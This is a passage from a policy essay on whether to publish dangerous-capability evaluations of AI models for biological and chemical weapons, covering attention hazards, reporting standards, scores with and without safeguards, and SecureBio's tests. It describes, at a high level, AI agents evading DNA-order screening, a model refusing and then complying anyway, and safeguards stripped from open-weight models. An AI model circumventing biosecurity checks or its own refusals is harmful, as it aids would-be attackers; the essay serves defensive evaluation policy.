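All these methods require guessing how attackers would use a publication, and there are few real cases to base the guess on. Atanda and colleagues cite one, al-Qaeda's anthrax programme. In their account, the group's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, copied methods from articles in *Science* and two medical journals, and al-Qaeda, guided entirely by the open literature, built a basic laboratory and began to grow anthrax bacteria.

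The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, a 2009 article based partly on documents from a computer that a journalist bought in Kabul, makes the journals look much less useful. Al-Zawahiri and a colleague started the programme in May 1999, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Zawahiri had read most of a book about such weapons and listed articles from it that he hoped somebody could obtain, but he thought the "fastest, safest, and cheapest way" was to find a specialist. They found a Pakistani microbiologist, who failed to get a strain of anthrax that causes disease and complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. The microbiologist's successor had a bachelor's degree. Al-Qaeda abandoned its laboratory in Kandahar after the US-led invasion of Afghanistan in October 2001.

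Harvard's Belfer Center describes the project as sophisticated and says that al-Zawahiri ran it personally, alongside the group's efforts to get a nuclear weapon. His involvement shows how much he wanted anthrax, but the failure to get a usable strain is better evidence of how far he got. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo also failed with anthrax, despite having plenty of money and equipment. It obtained only a harmless vaccine strain, which it spread over part of Tokyo in 1993.

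Al-Qaeda may have got more from public warnings than from published methods. In April 1999 al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying that they were easy to make. The Combating Terrorism Center suggests he may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in 1997 and said the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. This is an unusually clear example of an attention hazard, but it isn't conclusive. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest to Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Harmouch (2026) writes that al-Qaeda's leaders regarded getting weapons of mass destruction as an obligation years before the attacks of 2001. The warnings may have steered an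 existing ambition.

In terms of the formula, the warnings seem to have increased the number of attackers without much increasing their chance of success. A benchmark score could do the same. Like the bag of sugar, a headline saying that AI models can now help people make biological weapons contains no recipe.

States may respond to such headlines too. In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published in September 2026, Nathan Paxton argues that a state's interest in biological weapons may depend more on what it believes about a rival than on what the rival can do. He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that leaders tend to assume the worst about each other and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. Paxton suggests that China might therefore see American efforts to stay ahead in AI as a sign that the US is interested in biological weapons, and respond with a programme of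 its own, though he doesn't claim that this has happened. Lewis and colleagues describe a similar reaction by Japan when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol. Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons useful, and began to develop them.

By this argument, a government institute that reports a model's high score on weapons questions could alarm a rival government even if no terrorist can use the result. But secrecy can also alarm rivals, particularly if an institute that has always published its scores suddenly stops, so the argument is a better reason to word results carefully than to withhold them.

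One objection to these worries is that another publication hardly matters, because the open literature already contains most of what an attacker needs. Schwarzhoff (2003), in *Quantification of Open Source Research Publications in Biological Sciences*, tested this for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Scientists who had assessed weapons programmes reviewed 738 articles from four journals and rated each relevant one from 1 to 10 for its usefulness to someone developing a biological weapon. They also rated the education and equipment a reader would need, and how long it would take to turn the findings into a weapon.

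They judged 126 of the articles, or 17 percent, to be at least minimally relevant. The share was 5 percent in *Science* and 46 percent in the one issue they read of *Infection and Immunity*, a specialist journal. The 126 articles averaged 3.3 for relevance, and four scored 9. Schwarzhoff concludes that the literature contains a lot of exploitable information, but that only sophisticated state programmes could use most of it. Anyone using even the most relevant articles would have needed to do significant further experiments. The sample was small and the ratings were subjective, as Schwarzhoff acknowledges, but most of the debate at the time was based on anecdotes.

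The study supports publishing an ordinary scientific article, which adds one more item to a large literature that few attackers can use. It gives weaker support for publishing the answers to a dangerous-capability benchmark, because the experts who write them select the important information from that literature and check it, which an unskilled attacker can't do. An answer key could therefore give such an attacker something new even if every fact in it is already public.

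*Intelligence Support to the Life Science Community*, an article by Petro in the CIA's journal, adds a practical objection to secrecy. The US government could control early nuclear research because only a handful of people understood it. Biology has tens of thousands of researchers worldwide who build on each other's findings, and general restrictions could hinder work on vaccines and treatments. Petro describes a stricter test that a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences proposed in 1982. The panel wanted no restrictions on university research unless the technology met all of four conditions: it was developing fast and close to application; it had direct military uses or involved production techniques that did; it would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term benefit; and it was available only from the United States or from friendly countries that also controlled it. Most general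 knowledge about biology would fail the last condition and so remain unrestricted, but a weakness that one testing group has just discovered in one AI model could easily meet it.

### When publication helps the defence

Many people in computer security think that publication helps defenders more than attackers. The idea spread to AI in 2019, when OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a model that generates text, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that holding it back was futile. Other researchers argued that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them.

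Shevlane and Dafoe think this reasoning works for software because of features that other fields may lack. Programmers can often repair a flaw within weeks, the repair removes the problem completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw without help, so they learn less from publication. None of this applied when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete defence was to replace the locks. The balance is worse still for nuclear technology, since the plans for a uranium centrifuge don't help anyone build a better bunker.

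Misuse of AI often resembles the locks more than the software, because the weakness it exploits is hard to repair. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but someone would have to monitor calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade detectors. The defenders are often large technology companies, which gain less from published research because they could discover much of it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and that this happens more often than in computer security. They set aside the other benefits of openness, and they were writing in 2020 about research in general.

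Their reasoning gives different answers for different evaluation results. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is much like a software flaw if the model runs on its maker's servers, but more like the master key if the model is open-weight, because nobody can repair every copy. A detailed answer about making a weapon is like the centrifuge plans, because people developing treatments or detectors rarely need it in that form.

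The rise in the formula can be negative if publication leads to a repair. Suppose 50 attackers already know about a flaw, and each has a two in a million chance of using it to kill a million people, which makes 100 expected deaths. If publication tells 10 more attackers but also gets the flaw repaired before anyone uses it, it prevents all 100. If there is no repair, and the 10 new attackers have the same chance as the others, publication adds 20 expected deaths. Testers who count on a repair need to be fairly sure that it will happen.

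Lewis and colleagues recommend disclosing hazardous information in whatever way most favors good actors over bad ones, and they count nature as a bad actor. In 2011 two laboratories found changes that might let H5N1 bird flu spread between people. Publishing the details could help someone make such a virus on purpose, but without them health agencies would not know which mutations to watch for in the natural virus.

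A botulinum toxin reported in 2013 shows how hard it is to estimate the danger of publication. The researchers withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin seemed to work against it. Withholding the sequence also limited the number of laboratories that could look for a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacteria that produced the toxin, they found that it was less novel than it had seemed and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it.

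## Counting what secrecy costs

Errors last longer when fewer people can look for them, as happened with the botulinum toxin. The same could happen with a simple scoring error in an AI evaluation. Suppose the automated judge in the prank test gave no points to any answer longer than a page, and System D scored only 29 because its answers are long. Anyone who read ten of its transcripts would notice. If the testers withhold the transcripts, nobody corrects the score, and the school buys System D as the safe choice.

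*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) recognises that sharing full transcripts has this benefit but could also reveal something hazardous. It suggests that developers redact sensitive details that the result doesn't depend on, or send the riskiest reports only to evaluators with strong security.

Secrecy also delays people who could prepare. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) argues that published results give governments and other outsiders time to add safeguards and develop defences. This matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can reverse their release. A caretaker who learns in June that AI systems are good at furniture pranks can bolt down the staff-room chairs over the summer, instead of having to search for them in October.

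A developer may also hide a bad result by claiming that publishing it would endanger the public. McCaslin and colleagues point to companies in other industries that misled the public about safety. The drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, and Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests.

Testers should set these costs against the danger of publication. For uncaught errors, a rough formula is:

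cost of withholding = chance that the result is wrong × chance that outsiders would catch the error × harm that the correction would prevent

Suppose a developer reports that its model can't help anyone make a weapon, and there is a 2 percent chance that this is wrong. Outsiders with full details would have a 50 percent chance of catching the error, and a correction would prevent 1,000 expected deaths. Withholding everything then adds 10 expected deaths. If a redacted version would give outsiders a 40 percent chance of catching the error, publishing it would prevent eight of those deaths, and withholding the rest would add only two. Testers therefore need to estimate the harm from withholding each part of an evaluation separately. They should also have someone other than the developer estimate the chance that the result is wrong, because a developer is a poor judge of that chance.

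### A standard for model reports

Developers publish many of their results in model reports, also called system cards, which describe a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues released STREAM, a standard for what these reports should include about chemical and biological benchmarks. They revised their draft after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

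| Group | What a model report should include |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat model, the scores that would indicate a dangerous ability or rule one out, and an example question with an answer |
| Construction and marking | The number and format of the questions, who wrote and checked the answers, and how far markers agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and the prompts, tools and limits |
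| Model performance | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison and what to use instead |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, a forecast, any disagreements, and how long staff had to consider the results before release |

Under STREAM, a report gets one point for each criterion it fully satisfies, half a point if it meets only the minimum, and nothing otherwise. The points measure only the quality of the reporting, so a developer can get full marks for a badly designed test by describing it completely. That description at least lets readers see that the design is bad. Much of what STREAM requires would be useless to an attacker. For instance, it would embarrass a developer to disclose that staff had two days to consider the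 results before release, but the disclosure wouldn't be hazardous.

STREAM lets developers omit hazardous details in two ways. They can black out most of the example question and answer, as long as readers can still judge how complex the task is. In their sample, McCaslin and colleagues hide the pathogen, the genetic change and about 600 words of procedure, but tell readers that the question is roughly average in difficulty for the test. Developers can also leave out sensitive details, including elicitation methods, if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that body in the report.

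A developer can therefore get full credit for material the public never sees. This is a good rule because it removes most of the advantage of using danger as an excuse for secrecy. A company that won't show the material even to a government institute has more to explain.

### How model reports compare

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who helped write STREAM, then applied it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed, and were among the most detailed at the time. At most 23 of the 28 criteria apply to any one benchmark, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated markers.

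Reed and colleagues first counted a criterion if any report met it for any benchmark. By this generous measure, the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, including eight in full, and none met the other seven. The reports met fewer criteria for individual benchmarks. The Gemini report at least partly met no more than five of 19 applicable criteria for any benchmark, and the Claude report no more than 11 of 23. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 for one test and eight of 22 for another.

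The seven missing items included an example question, full details of elicitation and what evidence would have changed the conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum, which all three companies helped found, had recommended including a redacted example question weeks before the first of these reports.

Anthropic's report shows why publishing an example question matters. It includes a private benchmark of 33 questions about biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". Reed and colleagues point out that readers can't tell whether the questions test memory or planning, or whether a good answer is a general summary or precise technical instructions. A high score could mean that the model knows what is in an encyclopedia or that it could help run a weapons programme. Publishing one redacted question would make it much easier for readers to judge which, while giving attackers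 very little and keeping the other 32 out of training data.

Some omissions had nothing to do with danger. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores that other researchers had already published, and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology troubleshooting test, which suggests no progress. But it had used an easier multiple-choice format than SecureBio, the group behind the test, later recommended. In the harder format, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent.

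Reed and colleagues thought that reports were becoming more detailed, though they had studied only three. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers a broader but less exact comparison. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. For risk assessment, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Google DeepMind's reports were still less detailed than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the experts assessed, and almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests.

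These grades cover the quality of the tests as well as the reporting, so they don't show whether a 2026 report would do better under STREAM. The Future of Life Institute relies mostly on public evidence and acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, so a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing can get the same F as one that doesn't test.

Developers may be telling governments and each other more than they tell the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 organisations, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. It argues that this alone can't create public trust.

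### Conclusions without reasons

Even a report with plenty of scores may not explain why the developer thinks its model is safe. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, criticizes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for this. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. But o3 had matched or beaten human experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, and had done well on the other. OpenAI didn't explain why these scores put the model below the danger line. Anthropic did publish thresholds for many tests, but mostly without explaining what they meant. Stein-Perlman calls the threshold for the 33 weapons questions absurd, but readers can't easily judge who is right without seeing any of the questions.

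Stein-Perlman also argues that companies often fail to bring out their models' full ability. Meta concluded from its own tests that a model lacked dangerous hacking skills. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5 percent to 100 percent. The model wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests had not shown that, and outsiders caught the error only because they could repeat the tests. Google DeepMind raised a score for AI research ability from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one. Stein-Perlman describes his examples as cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic study.

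The companies have some answers. Anthropic's score on a set of research tasks was far below the one that the testing organisation METR had got from an older Anthropic model, but Anthropic said the two were not directly comparable. OpenAI concedes in its o3 report that evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may also say little because elicitation details might help attackers or competitors, or because they prefer to weigh all the evidence together while the science is young. Anthropic has since moved in that direction with its February 2026 policy, which puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

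Weighing the evidence as a whole is reasonable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that current tests can't yet rule out a given harmful ability, so no threshold can settle the matter. But an overall judgement needs more explanation than a threshold does, because readers can't work it out from the scores. Reed and colleagues propose that companies announce in advance an example of evidence that would significantly raise their estimate of the risk, without promising to be bound by it. Such an example would give attackers little they could use.

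A detailed report can lead to useful criticism even from people who accept its conclusion. In September 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed to design and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) agrees that this is likely, but finds that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that people had two to ten times the model's resources on one automated task, which may have made the model look weaker than it was. They could make this estimate because Anthropic had published the model's time limit and computing allowance. They couldn't check the experts' private judgements, and they found no sign that Anthropic had asked an outside group to do so.

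### Scores with and without safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should report scores both with and without safeguards. The score without safeguards estimates what an attacker could do after getting past them or stealing the model. The score with safeguards shows how well they work against the attacks that testers tried. Depending on the results, the two scores together lead to one of four conclusions.

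| | Model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Probably safe to release, even as an open-weight model | May be safe now, but needs better safeguards before its maker builds a more capable version |
| Dangerous ability found | May be safe on its maker's servers with restrictions, but not as an open-weight model | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

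A company that publishes only the score with safeguards could make a model in the bottom left of the table look like one in the top left. If it then released the model's files, attackers could strip out the safeguards and use the dangerous ability. If a company publishes only the score without safeguards, a well-protected model can look as bad as an unprotected one.

When Bowen and colleagues reviewed company practice in early 2025, Google had reported dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude for weapons-related abilities, without defining the term. Meta had said in one sentence that it had not detected meaningful uplift from Llama 3.1. OpenAI had published results for o1 both with and without safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues note that the version with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological tests.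 Retraining the model to stop refusing may have made it less capable, so the score without safeguards is not always an upper limit.

Outside testers have since had more access to models with safeguards removed. SecureBio, for example, tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological filters off and published its assessment. Developers also now sell the same model with different levels of protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model with different safeguards, so one score could not describe the danger of both.

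Two scores may also show attackers how much they would gain by defeating the safeguards. Bowen and colleagues accept that security can justify withholding some details. When it does, they want companies to publish at least whether the model crossed a threshold, and to give the full methods and results to a government institute. Even full results would be hard to compare across companies. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards work.

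### The worry about speeding up AI

Some people who worry about AI have opposed publishing capability results because they fear that impressive scores attract investment and show researchers what to improve, which leaves less time to make powerful systems safe. Paul Christiano, a researcher who had supported the founding of ARC Evals, which tested language models for dangerous abilities, disagreed in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing such information were five to 10 times the harm from faster progress.

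He thought that developers would take too few precautions if they underestimated their systems, and that governments would act mainly in response to evidence of dangerous abilities. The people advancing AI fastest already had a good idea of what models could do, so published results would mostly inform everyone else.

He also thought that faster progress now would partly pay for itself. If extra investment uses up the easy improvements early, there are fewer left for later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day in 2023 might give back half a day later, and that a day later would be worth at least twice as much, because researchers would have more powerful systems to study and governments would be paying attention. Counting the value of time in 2023 days, the net effect is:

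−1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0

Christiano considered any figure from 0 to 0.9 reasonable for the time given back. At 0.1 the net effect is a loss of 0.8 days, and at 0.9 it is a gain of 0.8 days, so whether there is a loss or a gain depends on a number nobody has measured. His case doesn't depend on a gain, though, because he thought extra investment was probably harmful on balance but better understanding was worth much more.

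His estimate isn't enough to decide whether to publish a weapons benchmark, because it leaves out the harm attackers could do with the results. He was mainly concerned with AI systems escaping human control. ARC Evals was more cautious than he wanted. When it described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude in August 2023, it left out the transcripts and the details of the agents it had built, which are programs that let a model carry out tasks step by step.

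Agents barely worked in 2023, and Christiano worried that sudden investment in them would produce a dangerous jump. By 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. Investors are unlikely to learn anything new from one more benchmark score. The government's reaction also fits Christiano's prediction that evidence of dangerous abilities would drive policy. It is still reasonable to object to publishing results that include a method, such as a better way to build an agent, because a competitor can copy it, but testers can usually publish the score without the method.

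### From a benchmark score to a real attack

The harm done by secrecy depends on how much the public would learn from the results. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a review by a data scientist who worked for years in biodefence, examines what biological evaluations measure and how far this is from an estimate of real-world risk. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a study of eight developers, found that models had quickly reached the top of the public benchmarks. It was hard to know what this meant for the risk of an attack, because benchmarks almost always leave out many complications of real work.

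Suppose an attack has five steps and a novice has a 50 percent chance of completing each one, so the chance of completing all five is about 3 percent. A model that makes one step certain might get a perfect score on a benchmark for that step, but it raises the novice's overall chance only to about 6 percent. If the novice can't do one of the other steps at all, the overall chance is still zero. A model that raises every step to 80 percent would score lower on the same benchmark but would raise the overall chance to about 33 percent.

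This makes some scores safer to publish. An attacker who reads that a model got 95 percent on a virology quiz doesn't learn whether it can help with the step where he is stuck. But he may need less from the score than a regulator, who has to know how likely an attack is. The attacker only has to know which model is best, and a benchmark can rank models correctly without measuring the risk. He can also try a few models himself. Once all the leading models score near the maximum, the benchmark no longer helps him choose between them, but a regulator learns little from it either.

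Newer tests come closer to real work, but their results can be just as hard to interpret. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI's model had to run weeks of simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms, including recovering from its own mistakes. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a threshold for a worrying result. Using harmless organisms makes the test much safer to describe publicly, but leaves readers to guess how the model would do with a dangerous one.

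OpenAI came closer to testing a real threat when it asked two pandemic scientists to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards. It withheld the specific findings because they might draw attention to harmful ideas, but published the experts' verdict that the model "shows weakness" at this task. That was a sensible choice about what to publish. However, the experts were imitating an attacker without specialised knowledge and used minimal, open-ended prompts, so readers can't infer from the verdict how the model would do with an attacker who knew as much as the experts did.

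## Biological and chemical results

OpenAI published its experts' verdict but withheld their findings, which is typical of biology, the field where testers have thought hardest about what to keep secret. They have good reason to be cautious, because a virus can keep spreading long after an attacker releases it, and a vaccine takes far longer to develop than a software patch.

But most people who have planned such attacks have failed. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, took figures from a database of plots by non-state attackers. The table covers only plots in which somebody apparently meant to release a harmful substance or organism.

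| | Plots | Led to a release | Caused at least 100 casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 (55 percent) | 11 (3 percent) |
| Biological | 89 | 23 (26 percent) | 0 |

A result that helps plotters with a step where they usually fail could therefore greatly increase the danger, particularly in biology, where no plot in the database has caused harm close to the scale that testers fear.

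### Scores

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical work in virus laboratories, focusing on why experiments fail. It covers methods that could be used for good or harm, but excludes openly hazardous material. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026), OpenAI's latest flagship model scored about 61 percent with its biological filters off. Human experts scored 21.6 percent. According to Chan and colleagues, when the test first appeared, the leading model scored 43.8 percent and virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1 percent. GPT-5.5 scored 52 percent in April 2026.

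A regulator can learn a lot from these figures, which show that models have gone from twice the experts' score to nearly three times it and are still improving. An attacker learns much less, because he could have guessed that the newest models know a lot of virology. A lead of three percentage points over OpenAI's previous flagship gives him little reason to prefer one model to the other, and he can't tell from the score which questions the model got right.

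SecureBio's main scores leave out any question that the model declined to answer. A model that refuses 90 questions out of 100 and gets eight of the other 10 right scores 80 percent, although an ordinary user would have received only eight correct answers. Publishing the share of refusals beside the score prevents readers from misunderstanding it.

The same report's result on SecureBio's Advanced Screening Evasion task is harder to justify publishing. Companies that make DNA to order check what customers ask for, so that nobody can buy the genes of a dangerous virus, and the task measures how well an AI agent can get around those checks. Without safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 72.8 percent. The versions with full safeguards refused the task every time, and OpenAI had corrected an early version that rarely refused.

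SecureBio published that score and named the model. Six months earlier, its researchers had disclosed less about a similar task. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on three jobs: designing pieces of DNA, programming a laboratory robot, and evading the checks on DNA orders. The paper printed the prompts for the first two jobs but omitted the prompt for the third "for safety reasons".

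The two decisions are consistent, because an attacker would learn from the score that a model version he can't obtain is good at something, whereas he could use the prompt straight away. Liu and colleagues had revised their prompts several times to get the best performance from the models, and had worded this one to hide its purpose. The prompt was therefore both a test item and an elicitation method, and anyone could have pasted it into another model.

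The score is also more useful to defenders than the prompt would be. A high score on evading DNA checks gives the companies and their regulators a reason to improve the checks. They may also want the prompt and other details, but SecureBio can share those with them privately.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the benchmark creates an attention hazard, but argue that the benefits outweigh it, partly because public literature already documents the abilities they test. But they also say that the evasion task has no published protocol and that the literature contains no methods for its hardest part. Both statements can be true if people have written about the general idea but not about how to carry it out. In that case, publishing the idea and the score adds little danger, while publishing a working method would add a lot.

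The paper's results table is more troubling than the score for GPT-6.2 Astra. It shows which four of the eight models always or almost always refused the evasion task, and it gives the names and scores of the four that did it, two of which are open-weight. This corresponds to the cell in the school example that showed System C to be the best choice for furniture, and a pupil could run System C at home.

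The individual scores would help an unskilled attacker choose a model, because he can't tell a good answer from a bad one and the benchmark's scorers have checked the answers. Liu and colleagues could reply that an attacker can find out in an afternoon which models refuse by trying them, but he still wouldn't know which of the willing models to trust. The researchers could have given DNA companies almost the same warning with a pooled result: the models that attempted the task averaged 55 percent, and 13 human experts averaged 22 percent. They could have sent the individual scores to the models' developers.

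Readers could also misunderstand the scores. Liu and colleagues give partial credit for each requirement a model meets, so a model could in principle score well without completing the whole task. The human experts may have done badly for reasons unrelated to biology, since they had up to five hours for each task and had to write code for jobs they would normally do with other tools. These details make the results less alarming and don't help attackers, so testers have no reason to leave them out.

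### Questions and answer keys

SecureBio has a written rule for withholding hazardous material from its reports. It treats material as hazardous if it falls within a set of questions that SecureBio thinks AI models should refuse to answer, or if SecureBio concludes that it is hazardous after consulting people from universities, civil society and governments. SecureBio also withholds protected intellectual property.

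The questions come from BioTIER, a benchmark that measures whether models refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, 15 experts with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts and agreed on them over three rounds of review.

| Set of prompts | Number | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Nobody |
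| Biomedical research that others could misuse | 149 | Verified researchers only |
| Related biology | 144 | Everyone |

The first two sets, 398 prompts in all, make up the refusal set. SecureBio in effect applies the same standard to itself as to models, under which an evaluator's report should not tell the public anything a chatbot should not. This is a good rule for test items and transcripts because the experts drew the line before any particular test took place, so a tester can't move it to hide an embarrassing result. The rule also suggests how to share withheld material. Verified researchers could receive material from the second set, while material from the first would go only to people who have to act on it.

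The rule has gaps. A list of questions can't include a danger nobody has thought of, which is why the outside consultation matters. If the headteacher's testers had written a refusal set in advance, it would have covered glue and whoopee cushions but not the bell. BioTIER doesn't yet cover chemistry, though SecureBio plans to add it. Only AI developers and verified researchers can obtain the prompts, so most readers can't check whether SecureBio has drawn the line reasonably.

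The rule also doesn't cover whether to publish a score, because a score doesn't contain answers to any of the 398 prompts. A tester could follow the rule and still publish a ranking of the best models for evading DNA checks.

SecureBio limits how far others can use danger as an excuse to withhold results. Developers see its reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove a result for making their model look bad. When SecureBio withholds something, it tells readers whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

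SecureBio also withholds some questions to keep its scores accurate. It shares one set of tasks with nobody outside the group, and regularly compares a model's results on those tasks with its results on the others. A model that scored 40 percent on the hidden tasks and 61 percent on the others would probably have been trained on the others. SecureBio gives developers only overall scores, so that they can't identify individual questions and tune a model to them.

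An older benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), avoided the need for secrecy by using questions that were safe to publish. Released in 2024, it contains multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. Its makers asked about knowledge related to the most dangerous information, as a stand-in for it, and filtered out sensitive material before release. Anyone can therefore run the test, including researchers who want to check a developer's claims.

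A proxy measures the dangerous ability only indirectly. A high score may reflect only background knowledge, not the ability to help with an attack. The developer may also have trained the model on the questions, since they are public.

Meta dealt with this by combining public and private tests. Its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) sorts biological tests into three groups: public tests, including WMDP; private tests of dual-use skills, including the Virology Capabilities Test; and private tests of work that corresponds directly to harmful organisms or to deliberate stand-ins for them. Meta could then report that its open-weight model did no better than three comparable models across the full set of tests, without publishing the private questions. Outsiders can repeat only the public tests, but a very different score on those would give them reason to doubt the rest.

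### Answers and expert opinions

A benchmark with harmless questions can still produce dangerous transcripts. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) deals with this by setting a release policy for each of four levels of answer, from a refusal to a complete procedure. Zhu, Liu and Gu put 480 prompts to five AI systems and sorted the 2,400 answers into these levels. The following numbers are approximate, calculated from the paper's percentages.

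| Level of answer | Answers | Release policy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or general concepts | 1,534 | Generally public after routine screening |
| Useful details but no complete procedure | 809 | May need redaction |
| Complete procedure | 57 | Withheld from the public |

The policy lets the testers release nearly two-thirds of the answers with little work and withhold only about 2 percent completely. They can also publish the level they assigned to each answer without its text, so other researchers can check their statistics. Researchers who need the withheld material can apply for it. They have to state their purpose, their institution and how they plan to handle the data, and may receive only the minimum they need.

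Zhu and colleagues used a computer program to assign most of the levels, and it missed about one in 11 of the answers that human reviewers considered detailed or worse. If testers relied on the program alone, they would mark some of those answers for easy release, so routine screening has to include people who would recognise a dangerous detail.

The other problem is that answers that are safe individually may be dangerous together. The 480 prompts are variations on only 24 scenarios, and each scenario has 100 answers. A redactor working on one answer at a time might black out only a quantity in one and only a material in another, so that a reader could recover both. Zhu and colleagues warn that partial details may become useful in combination. Testers should therefore redact all the answers to a scenario together, using a single list of details to remove. For most purposes, a few examples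 would be enough and much safer to release than 100.

A well-redacted example can still be informative. In its assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio printed an answer in which the model refused to recommend software for a harmful purpose and then recommended some anyway. SecureBio replaced the purpose and the software names with square brackets, so readers can see how the refusal failed without learning anything about biology.

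Expert judgements are usually safer to publish than transcripts because they are more general. Three SecureBio scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours questioning early versions of GPT-5.5. They concluded that the model's caution probably limited its help to novices, but that the model might help experienced people with planning. They also gave it a set of samples and a research aim, and asked it to plan experiments. Its proposals largely matched a real, unpublished follow-up study. This is good evidence of the model's ability, and SecureBio could report it without naming the study.

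A judgement can also correct the impression a score gives. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that a version of the model without safeguards got the highest score so far on evading DNA checks. The report adds that the model relied on a known method that would be inconvenient in practice, but doesn't identify it. A reader who saw only the record score would probably have been more worried than the evidence justified. An attacker gains a little from the report by learning that some known method works against one commercial system.

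More specific judgements give an attacker more guidance. He learns very little from reading that "the model is weak at planning", but if he reads that "the model failed at the third step but solved the fourth", he knows where to look for other help and where he can rely on the model. Testers can publish the general verdict along with the number of experts, their fields, the hours they spent and whether they disagreed, and share the account of each step only with the developer and the government.

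### Trials with people

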